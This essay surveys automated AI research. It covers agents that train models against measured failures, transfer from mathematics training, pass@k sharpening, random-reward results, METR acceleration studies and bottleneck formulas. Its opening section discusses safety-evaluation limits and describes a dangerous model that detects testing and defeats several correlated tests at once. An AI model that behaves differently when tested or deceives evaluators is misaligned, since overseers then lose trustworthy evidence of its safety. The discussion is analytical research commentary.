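By August, Anthropic's agents were working on problems closer to everyday safety training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures (2026)* describes agents that train a model to avoid one measured failure at a time, such as deception, flattery or giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, a hundredth to a thousandth of the data that published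 recipes use for this stage of training. The resulting model scored close to the released Opus 4.8 on alignment.

That is a strong result for ten failures that people had already described and learned to measure, but a failure that nobody has written a test for would not have affected the scores. According to the paper, the result doesn't directly apply to alignment overall, and Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

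### Behavior that tests may not reveal

People most want to know how an advanced model will behave when it could do serious harm, but developers can't put it in that situation to find out. Bowkis and colleagues explain that researchers instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests, the model's internal activity and weaker models trained to misbehave. Researchers then have to judge how much these substitutes reveal about the real case, and no program checks that judgement.

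Combining evidence from several tests is a separate difficulty, because the tests may fail for the same reason. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. But suppose that 5% of the time, a dangerous model detects that it is being tested, and all three tests then fail. The chance that all three miss it is now at least 5%, or at least fifty times as high, even though each result was reported correctly.

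People make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to make them harder to catch, for several reasons. Copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots, and they can produce more studies than anyone could compare. Some of their errors may also differ from human ones. For example, an agent might save a test for deceptive behavior in a file called scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. And training that rewards approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice.

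These are arguments about what could go wrong, with no estimate of how often it would. Other fields have made progress despite poor individual judgement because later experiments exposed the errors. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, but they dropped the idea after experiments and a better theory. Capabilities research has the same protection, since a bad training method eventually produces a worse model. But a mistaken conclusion that a model is safe might come to light only after the model's release, when it could be too late to correct.

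Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to prepare AI systems for such work. One is to break a hard judgement into parts that people can check, though combining the parts remains a problem. The other is to train a model on tasks with reliable checks and hope that what it learns carries over to tasks without them.

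## Whether training on mathematics improves coding and research

Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. If training on mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked reliably, transfers strongly to AI research, then AI research may not need a verifier of its own.

Training on mathematics could help with coding and research in three ways. Some skills apply in both fields. For example, a model that learns to count combinations for an olympiad problem can also estimate how long a program will run. A model might also acquire general habits, such as backtracking from a failed approach or checking an answer before giving it. Finally, developers can reuse the training methods and software they built for mathematics. Reusing methods isn't transfer in the strict sense, since the model still has to train on the new task, and that task needs a verifier.

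### From mathematics to coding contests

In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on about 49,000 mathematics problems. Both models had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The reinforcement learning included no programming problems, yet both models improved on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They improved on every topic, and most on mathematical ones such as combinatorics.

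The researchers then trained the models on 8,520 programming problems. The smaller model's score had risen by 6.8 points after the training on mathematics and now rose by another 7.4, so mathematics provided almost half of the total gain. Checking 1,024 mathematical answers took about four seconds, compared with over nine minutes for 1,024 programs.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 published models that were good at mathematics and found that most had not improved much in other fields. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written solutions. To isolate this difference, the researchers trained one base model both ways on the same problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, reused Huan's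 mathematics data on the same base model and on Google's Gemma 3.

The table shows scores before and after training on mathematics alone. AIME is an American competition whose answers are whole numbers. The studies tested their models differently, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Starting model | Training method | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reinforcement learning | 39.0% → 53.6% | 37.6% → 44.4% |
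| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reinforcement learning | 50.2% → 67.4% | 53.1% → 58.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, 2025 run | Reinforcement learning | 9.3% → 38.0% | 29.7% → 40.6% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, 2025 run | Imitation | 9.3% → 37.0% | 29.7% → 21.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, 2026 run | Reinforcement learning | 14.0% → 25.2% | 29.4% → 35.3% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, 2026 run | Imitation | 14.0% → 48.7% | 29.4% → 18.8% |
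| Gemma-3-12B-IT | Reinforcement learning | 17.4% → 21.8% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | Imitation | 17.4% → 23.9% | 30.5% → 8.9% |

Across the Qwen results, reinforcement learning on mathematics helps with contest programming and imitation hurts it. Gemma's coding score hardly changed after reinforcement learning, but its mathematics score didn't improve much either, so there was little improvement to transfer.

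Some of the damage from imitation training may be superficial. In the 2026 tests, both imitation-trained models scored 0% on a science benchmark where the untrained Qwen model scored 42.2%. The benchmark allows only 4,096 tokens per response, and these models had learned to write long solutions, so they may have reached the limit before answering.

Some of the apparent transfer may also be superficial. Huan and colleagues measure transfer with a transferability index, the average relative gain on other benchmarks divided by the average relative gain on mathematics. Their model trained with reinforcement learning has an index of about 80% for reasoning tasks outside mathematics. But nearly 90% of the summed gains on those tasks come from one planning benchmark, ACPBench, where its score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured 54.3% on ACPBench for the same model before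 training. The 10.7% starting score therefore probably reflects how Huan and colleagues ran the benchmark more than how well the model could plan.

### Strategies and habits

Reinforcement learning may preserve other skills better because the model learns from its own attempts. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity and word choice much less than training by imitation did. On mathematics problems, the words whose ranking changed most included "But" and "So", which often introduce a correction or a conclusion. This fits the idea that the model learned a general habit of checking its reasoning, although a model can write "But" without checking anything.

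Cheng, Huang and colleagues examined whether training on mathematics changed the methods the Qwen model used. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions before training and another 16 after, and had a language model group the answers by method. Training reduced the average number of methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that none of the 16 earlier answers to that question had used. On one programming problem, the original model always compared every pair of positions in a text. After training on mathematics alone, it used binary search, a much faster method, in 11 of its 16 answers.

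They also developed a theory of how such shifts can help or hurt. In a simplified model, training leaves a set S of favoured strategies and removes the rest. The new probability of a strategy z in S is its old probability divided by the old probability of the whole set:

P_new(z) = P_old(z) / P_old(S)

Suppose that a model tries strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that training on mathematics favours A and B so strongly that the model stops trying C. If A and B keep their relative frequencies, the probability of B rises to 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%. The model is then more likely to solve a programming problem that requires B, but it can no longer solve one that requires C, even though the training never penalized an attempt at that problem.

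*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) concludes that strategy transfers between fields but that execution still needs practice in the field itself. It trained models on artificial puzzles and tested them on mathematics. The model trained on a mixture of puzzles was better at choosing an approach, while the one trained on a single type was better at long mechanical calculations. If the same holds for AI research, a model trained on mathematics might plan an experiment sensibly and then mishandle the data.

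### Fields that need their own training data

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 examples from each field separately and then on all of them together. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved with training on other fields. Performance on logic puzzles, program prediction and table questions improved mainly when the training included examples of the same kind. Training on the mixture worked about as well in each field as training on that field alone, and sometimes better.

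Their explanation is that the base models had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reasoning practice brought out what they had learned. Logic grid puzzles were much rarer in that data. On these puzzles, two 7-billion-parameter models trained mainly on mathematics scored 1% or less, while the model trained on all six fields scored 39.4%.

If this explanation is correct, transfer to AI research will vary by task. Training data includes a great deal of machine learning code and many papers, but few records of failed experiments or of why researchers dropped an idea.

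Training on harder mathematics may also transfer less well. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model on only the difficult problems, it scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% when trained on all the problems. But its score on HumanEval, a set of easy programming exercises, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%, and its score on LiveCodeBench barely changed. These results come from one small model, but they are a reason not to assume that progress on the hardest mathematics improves everything else.

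Later studies disagree about whether training on mathematics helps or hurts performance in other fields. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that mathematics was the best of four fields to train on and improved performance in the other three. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which training on mathematics improved puzzle-solving by 13.35% but reduced coding performance by 3.23%. In *WildSci* (2026), a small model trained on mathematics did not improve at science, although training on science improved its mathematics.

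*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compared the model updates from training on different fields, using the cosine measure that Wilson and colleagues applied to wrong labels. Mathematics and code had the most negative cosine of any pair, so training on one slightly opposed the changes that the other required. But nearly all the values were within 0.15 of zero, and the paper suggests that its base models were already so good at both subjects that little shared improvement was left.

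The starting model explains some of the disagreement. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on the same problems. Qwen's score on a test of using software tools fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while Gemma's rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. Results from one model therefore cannot be used to predict how mathematical training will affect a research agent built on another.

### Pass@k and the sharpening objection

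Training might also raise scores without teaching the model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, the expected value is

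pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time, and a trained model always solves five of them and never solves the others. The trained model has the higher pass@1, 50% versus 10%. With 100 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves all ten, and the trained model still solves five.

Yue and colleagues found this crossover repeatedly in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, they found at least one valid argument for 24 of the problems.

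In the 2026 experiment by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, the result depended heavily on the test. The table gives the Qwen model's scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Benchmark | Pass@1 | Pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| CodeContests, programming | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| BoxNet, a reasoning puzzle | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

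Each AIME year has 30 problems, so the fall in the first row and the rise in the second are each two problems. The programming row is the most relevant to transfer. Training on mathematics raised the first-attempt success rate by six points but hardly changed the share of problems that the model could solve in 1,024 attempts, so in this case the transfer to programming was almost entirely sharpening. BoxNet is the clearest counterexample, since training on mathematics allowed the model to solve puzzles that it had previously failed to solve in 1,024 attempts.

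Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply directly to Yue and colleagues in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, where they blame the choice of training problems. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can't expand what the model can solve, but it can reduce the variety of its answers. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

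Sharpening can also produce new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that small gains in the reliability of each step multiply over a long argument. If a model gets each of 50 steps right 80% of the time, it completes the argument about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13, without having learned any new steps.

The dispute matters less than it seems for research without a verifier. A high pass@1,024 is useful only if something can identify a correct answer among the 1,024 attempts, as Lean can for proofs. An AI company that asks a model for a research plan can't test a thousand plans, so it needs the first few to be good. Sharpening makes the first few better, but it wouldn't help with ideas that the base model almost never produces.

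### Improvement from random rewards

In 2025 Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, about three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. Random rewards helped two other model families, Llama and OLMo2, very little or made them worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

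Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations for the gains. The first is that the training algorithm limits the size of each update in a way that may favour answers the model already tends to give, and Qwen's usual style of reasoning happens to work well. The second is that Qwen may have memorized the benchmark. It could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that random rewards make Qwen retrieve memorized answers. The third is that the gains come from the strength of the model, and some models outside the Qwen family have also improved.

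*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied random and correct rewards to versions of a model saved at different points during its initial training. The early versions barely improved with either. Later versions improved with correct rewards, but random rewards led to high accuracy only after further initial training, and only in some runs. Random rewards evidently bring out abilities that a model already has.

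These results weaken many claims of transfer. If a model's coding score rises after training on mathematics, the model may have learned something useful from the mathematics, or any training of that kind might have had the same effect. A fair test would also train a second copy on the same problems with random rewards, and count only the difference between the two copies' coding scores as transfer. The table of coding results compares trained models with their starting points, so it doesn't separate the two effects.

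In the 2026 experiment, the Qwen model's score on CoQA, which tests reading comprehension in conversations, rose from 11.8% to 53.6% after training on mathematics. The model probably learned to finish its answers and state them clearly, since mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught it to read. This helps users, but the model only needs to learn it once, so more mathematics wouldn't keep producing gains of this size.

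### Lean compared with mathematics in prose

The skills of a prover trained only in Lean might transfer less to coding and research than those of a model trained on ordinary mathematics. AlphaProof's network outputs Lean tactics, so it can't be used to design an experiment. A general model that practises in Lean keeps its other abilities, but much of what it learns may be the names of Mathlib's lemmas and how particular tactics behave. On the other hand, Lean rejects invalid arguments even when they reach the right answer, so its rewards should favour careful reasoning.

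No published study appears to have trained two copies of a model on the same problems, one in Lean and one in prose, and compared them on other tasks. The evidence that exists is indirect:

- *PhysProver* (2026) trained a prover on physics theorems in Lean. It improved on some mathematics problems in Lean but did worse on those at the level of AIME. All of these tests were in Lean, so they don't measure transfer to prose.
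- *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples that a program could check exactly. Its score on MATH-500, which uses ordinary prose, rose from 13% to 65%. The paper attributes this to transfer, since the training included no examples in the benchmark's format, but a starting score of 13% suggests that the original model often failed to present an answer properly.
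- *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) rewarded a model for logical arguments that passed a formal check. The model improved on logic problems written in English, though these had a clear deductive structure.

The last two studies, neither of which used Lean, show that exact formal checks can improve reasoning in ordinary language, at least on related tasks. But Goedel-Prover-V2 had trouble with error messages in the LEAP experiments, which is evidence against such a benefit.

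### From software engineering to research

A contest problem is fully specified and requires a single answer. Software engineering is closer to research than contest problems are, because an agent has to explore a large body of code, decide what to change and test the result. The strongest evidence of transfer to this kind of work comes from training on other long, non-mathematical tasks.

In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on 363 office tasks, such as reviewing a company's subscriptions across contracts and spreadsheets. None involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, rose by 5.8 points. The trained model reread less material and wrote shorter changes, and the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test nearly doubled. The researchers work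 for Surge AI, which built the tasks. They think that long tasks teach a model to keep track of its goals and check its work, but they call this a hypothesis because they didn't train a comparison model on short office tasks.

In a second study from the company, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 programming tasks. Its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks. On SWE-Marathon, whose projects can take many hours, it completed 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. The original model had usually come close to succeeding, and on one benchmark its median failed attempt passed 86% of the required tests. After training, the model was better at implementing every requirement and at designing tests that could expose its own mistakes. This is transfer from programming to harder programming, but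 these habits would also be useful in research.

Looking things up is another such habit. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on proof problems while letting it search a textbook. The model became better at finding information in a different collection of documents. Models trained on the same kind of problems with the passages already chosen for them did worse on that test than the original model. The improvement apparently came from practice at searching, which mathematics training normally leaves out.

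The reuse of methods is easier to document. Mehta and colleagues trace reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards from mathematics and instruction following to short programs, and then to long software tasks. A model learns nothing from pass-or-fail rewards when every attempt fails, so Mehta and colleagues changed the reward to give partial credit for each requirement met, but no credit if the new code broke something that had worked before. Other teams have now applied the method to machine learning itself. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trains agents directly on machine learning engineering tasks instead of relying on transfer from mathematics.

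Nobody appears to have published a test of whether training on mathematics improves research decisions. A researcher could train one copy of a model on mathematics and another with random rewards, then compare the experiments they choose. The progress of commercial models doesn't show whether training on mathematics helps, because their developers train them on many kinds of task at once and rarely disclose the mixture.

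Some of the habits may also be wrong for research. A correct calculation gives the same answer every time, so repeating it unchanged earns no extra reward in mathematics. Noisy machine learning experiments need repeating, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated them in TasteVal. If training suppresses strategies that earn nothing, as Cheng, Huang and colleagues' theory predicts, more training on mathematics could make this weakness worse. Practice on noisy experiments with known results would be more likely to help.

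## What the record of mathematics implies for forecasts of automated AI research

Even if training on mathematics teaches a model little about research, the history of the field might still predict how fast AI will take over its own development. An argument from one to the other needs four premises:

1. AI automated mathematics quickly.
2. Cheap, exact checking was one of the main causes.
3. Enough of AI research has such checks, or researchers can create them.
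4. The remaining work will not hold everything else up.

If each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be 41%. If any were false, mathematics would give no reason to expect AI research to be automated quickly, but that wouldn't show that automation will be slow.

### What AI automated in mathematics, and why

One objection to the first premise is that AI automated only part of mathematics. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates a personal productivity gain of about 50% from AI, although AI often does in minutes what used to take hours. The rest of the work includes thinking of theorems, writing them down and reorganizing everything until it is clear. But AI helped settle about a third of the 100 most-mentioned open problems within six months, whether or not anyone had time to understand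 the proofs. The premise is therefore true of proving stated theorems. By analogy, AI should make fast progress on the parts of AI research where somebody can state the target in advance.

The second premise needs more revision, because general models won olympiad gold and solved their first Erdős problems with proofs written in prose. Daniel Litt said in an interview with Epoch AI that the biggest obstacle to automating research, in mathematics as in every other field, was that models couldn't do tasks that take a person six months. If he was right, the progress came from improvements in general ability, and little of it came from checking.

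But companies trained those general models partly on problems with known answers, which are also easy to check. The premise still holds without the word "exact". Removing it helps the argument, since AI research has many approximate checks and few exact ones. It also makes the premise harder to test, because the same models improved at nearly everything during this training.

### Hilton's forecast and Greenblatt's reply

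Jacob Hilton, who works on AI alignment theory at the research group ARC, published a forecast in 2025 that relies on the link between checking and speed. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Hilton thought it plausible that AI would be vastly superhuman at mathematics but worse than people at most white-collar jobs for several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Vastly superhuman" meant that a system could formally prove or disprove, within a couple of hours, anything a mathematician could settle in about ten years.

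Hilton's main reason was that AI had surpassed people after relatively little research effort in fields where automatic feedback is easy to get, such as board games and video games. Mathematics seemed to need only two more things, a way to generate suitable problems and a reliable translation into formal language. Hilton thought both were within reach, but did not think they explained the progress up to then.

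Other work would lag because feedback on it is slow and expensive. Companies would eventually pay for that feedback where the work was valuable enough, but Hilton thought building the infrastructure could take two to five years or more. AI revenue also suggested a lag. It was around 0.01% of world output and would reach only 1% by 2033 even if it grew tenfold every four years.

The forecast deliberately left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the forecast might depend heavily on this exclusion. An AI far better than humans at every task that is easy to check could probably do much of the coding and some small-scale research. Greenblatt guessed that automating all research engineering would make AI progress about three times as fast, though that automation would also require skill at some less formal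 tasks.

Greenblatt nevertheless agreed with Hilton's conclusion, and agreed more strongly with a version in which AI can't yet fully automate AI research. They expected the same order of events, but Greenblatt's point affects how long a gap to expect, because faster AI research would bring the other kinds of automation sooner.

Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter discussing the 2025 olympiad gold medals guessed that companies had taught their models to check informal proofs instead of relying on formal ones. The person who replied accepted this, but guessed that known answers had also been important and pointed out that people can't supply those for problems beyond human ability.

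About a year later, Hilton wrote in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that the forecast had, if anything, underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics. It is less clear whether any system meets Hilton's definition. OpenAI's model needed about three hours for an average result in its October release, but the release covered only one in eleven of the problems the model had attempted. Nobody knows how many of the others a mathematician could have solved in ten years.

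The other half of the forecast has also held so far, since no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees in November. There is therefore a gap between mathematics and office work, but it is too recent to tell whether it will last for years.

### METR's test of public discoveries

If easily checked results were enough for AI to speed up a field, it should already have sped up every field that has them. In August 2026 METR looked for such speedups in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, which collects records of discoveries to test whether they have come faster since about January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

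Security flaws in software showed the sharpest change. The flaws reported in cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. OpenSSL, an encryption library, went from 6 to 39 by early August, and Firefox from 210 to 342. Microsoft's reports ran at about 2.5 times the 2025 rate. The share of cURL flaws that were low-severity fell from 78% to 61%, so the increase was not only in minor flaws. In one database, flaws that attackers exploit grew by only 10% in the first half of the year, while reported flaws grew by 45%.

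In mathematics, the evidence of acceleration varied from list to list. Combinatorics papers on the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, but METR doesn't count papers as discoveries. Solutions to Erdős problems had accelerated, though their dates were unreliable. Just under two problems a year from Ben Green's list of 100 open problems were settled from 2019 to 2025, and people or AI then settled two more and half of a third. AI settled one of the 18 problems on Stephen Smale's list. A list of 78 problems in computational geometry showed no acceleration, and the Hilbert and Millennium lists were too short to show a trend. Most of the famous results came after the study.

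The third group matters most for AI research because it consists of algorithms and software that people have been trying to improve for years.

| Series | How people check an entry | Record up to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Train a small language model | About 700 times as fast as in 2019, with a small share from five AI contributions |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Train an image classifier | AI cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23% |
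| Hutter Prize | Compress and restore a gigabyte of text | No new record since October 2023 |
| Gurobi, a commercial optimizer | Rerun a fixed set of problems | Annual gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB, a library of optimization problems | Test the proposed solution | Largest waves of improvement in late 2019 and early 2020 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | Play 20,000 games against a fixed opponent | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 |
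| Matrix multiplication exponent | Check a proof | Down 0.0024 in total over six improvements since 2010 |

METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven. Each of these checks takes far less computation than pretraining a leading model, so the table is strong evidence that a verifier that needs little computation is not enough to produce acceleration. METR suggests that fields might differ because people spent more on AI in some of them, some problems suit language models better, or some data is poor. Companies may also be keeping their discoveries secret, which is especially likely for methods of training AI. METR quotes Anthropic's statement that it limited how much its public model Fable 5 would help with building leading language models.

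One of the seven series, the matrix multiplication exponent, changed completely within three months. OpenAI's October proof lowered it 29 times as far as all the work from 1990 to 2024 had. A flat record is therefore weak evidence about what will happen next year. However, this is the only series in the table that advances by proof, so it belongs with mathematics. The others depend on how well a program runs, and a theorem about enormous matrices doesn't make those programs faster.

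In public data, AI research lags mathematics by at least several months. The third premise is more plausible if the progress is happening inside companies, where METR's series can't measure it.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose that a share s of a project's working time becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same. The project then takes (1 − s) + s/k of its old time, so the total speedup is

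1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Amdahl's law applies again here, this time to a research project instead of a training run. With s = 0.5 and k = 100, the project takes 0.505 times as long as before, a speedup of about 2.

| Share of the work sped up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI does half of the work 100 times as fast, speeding up that half further achieves almost nothing, and only giving AI a larger share of the work helps. The formula gives Greenblatt's threefold speedup if engineering takes two-thirds of the time and becomes instantaneous. The 50% gain that dynomight reports corresponds to a share of about one-third.

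The formula is a serious objection to the fourth premise, but it relies on three assumptions that can each fail in research: the steps happen one after another, each project still needs the same amount of every step, and faster work in one step doesn't change the others.

The most important failure occurs when work that has become faster replaces work that is still slow. Take a project with 50 days of coding and 50 days of experiments. If coding becomes 100 times as fast, the project takes 50.5 days. But the team might also use the faster coding to rewrite its training software, drop unpromising runs early and analyse old data before starting new runs. If this halves the time for experiments, the project takes 25.5 days, and the speedup is 3.9 instead of 2. As dynomight points out, batteries at 1% of today's price would change the whole energy system.

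The assumptions can also fail in ways that reduce the speedup. If AI does 90% of a project 100 times as fast, but people need a tenth of the original project time to review the AI's work, the speedup falls from 9.2 to 4.8. When code is quick to write, researchers may also propose so many experiments that they spend longer waiting for processors.

Economic models often allow one input to replace another. Karthik Tadepalli uses one from Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

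labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and AI, and compute means the processors available for experiments. In the first model, a hundredfold increase in labour alone makes progress 12.6 times as fast. In the bottleneck formula, speeding up 55% of the work 100 times makes progress only 2.2 times as fast. The first model has no ceiling because more thought can always make up for fewer experiments, which is never possible in the bottleneck formula. Real research is probably somewhere in between. A careful researcher can avoid many wasted runs, but thought alone can't settle whether a new method will work in a much larger AI model.

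### Acceleration inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence about the fourth premise. METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a tentative estimate that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

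The estimate is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's index of benchmark scores has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80%. The index covers well-defined tasks, so it can't show whether progress has also doubled on work without a clear answer.

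A doubling can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress on a similar index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, when AI was contributing little to research. That acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of AI capability progress requires a much larger speedup of researchers. Capability also depends on training compute, so algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally to algorithmic progress, labour has to grow by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses about ten times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

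If those figures are right, limits on other inputs cancelled most of the speedup but did not stop progress. The two formulas fit this equally well but give different forecasts. A tenfold speedup of 56% of the work also doubles the total. If the shares stay fixed, the total can never exceed 2.25 times its original level, but there is no such limit if labour can keep replacing compute.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more processors for their experiments, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli is referring to the compute used for research, not for training the models. In Greenblatt's model, if labour and research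 compute grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the combined effect. AI speeds up research considerably on either account, but on Tadepalli's it needs far more hardware.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise considers both algorithms and hardware important. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities, but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because companies use compute to find and test better algorithms as well as to train the final model.

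Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this includes reinforcement learning, though a commenter there points out that the largest models may have used more. Testing a recipe at the full size of many commercial models therefore costs less than the $140 million estimated earlier for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

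Some algorithms also bring much benefit only in large training runs. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that two innovations account for 91% of the efficiency gains it extrapolated to runs of 2 × 10²³ operations. These are the transformer design and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, and both help large models far more than small ones. Together, the other innovations it tested improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten. If future breakthroughs are similar, a search that relies on small trials will tend to miss them, which is a further problem for the third premise.

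Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks scale dependence matters less for forecasts than it seems. In one made-up example, a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that would have taken 10²⁶ with last year's algorithms, a gain of 3.3 times. Part of that gain comes from the larger run. At last year's scale of 10²⁵, the new algorithms do as well as the old ones would with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5 times. Forecasts of progress without new hardware should use the 2.5 figure. Davidson expects the two figures to be close if companies compare their algorithms every few months, since training runs grow little in that time. Companies have not published the data that would confirm this.

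### Advantages that AI research has over mathematics

Most of the differences so far have counted against AI research, but one advantage is that it can tolerate mistakes that would ruin a proof. Suppose a company adopts 20 changes to its training recipe, of which 15 make training 1% faster and five, accepted by mistake, make it 0.5% slower. Training is still about 13% faster overall, whereas a proof that relies on 20 lemmas, five of them false, proves nothing. A company can therefore make progress with a verifier that would be useless in mathematics, as long as the mistakes it accepts do little harm. This tolerance doesn't extend to judging whether a model is safe, where one wrong conclusion may matter more than many right ones.

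Partial success is also useful, as it is with GPU kernels. A company can use a training method that achieves only half the hoped-for gain.

AI research also attracts more money than mathematics, because its results improve products that companies sell. Hilton expected companies to pay for slow and expensive feedback once a task was valuable enough, and few tasks are more valuable to an AI company than improving its models. METR's security data may show the effect of spending, since Anthropic alone announced that it was donating up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing flaws. Although money can't shorten a month-long training run to a day, it can pay for many runs at once and for experts to grade the results.

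Finally, progress in AI research improves the system that does the research. A better training method can produce a better researcher, whereas most new theorems don't make the next one easier for a model to prove. Because of this feedback, which Hilton left out, rapid progress could follow even a slow start.

### What a single case can support

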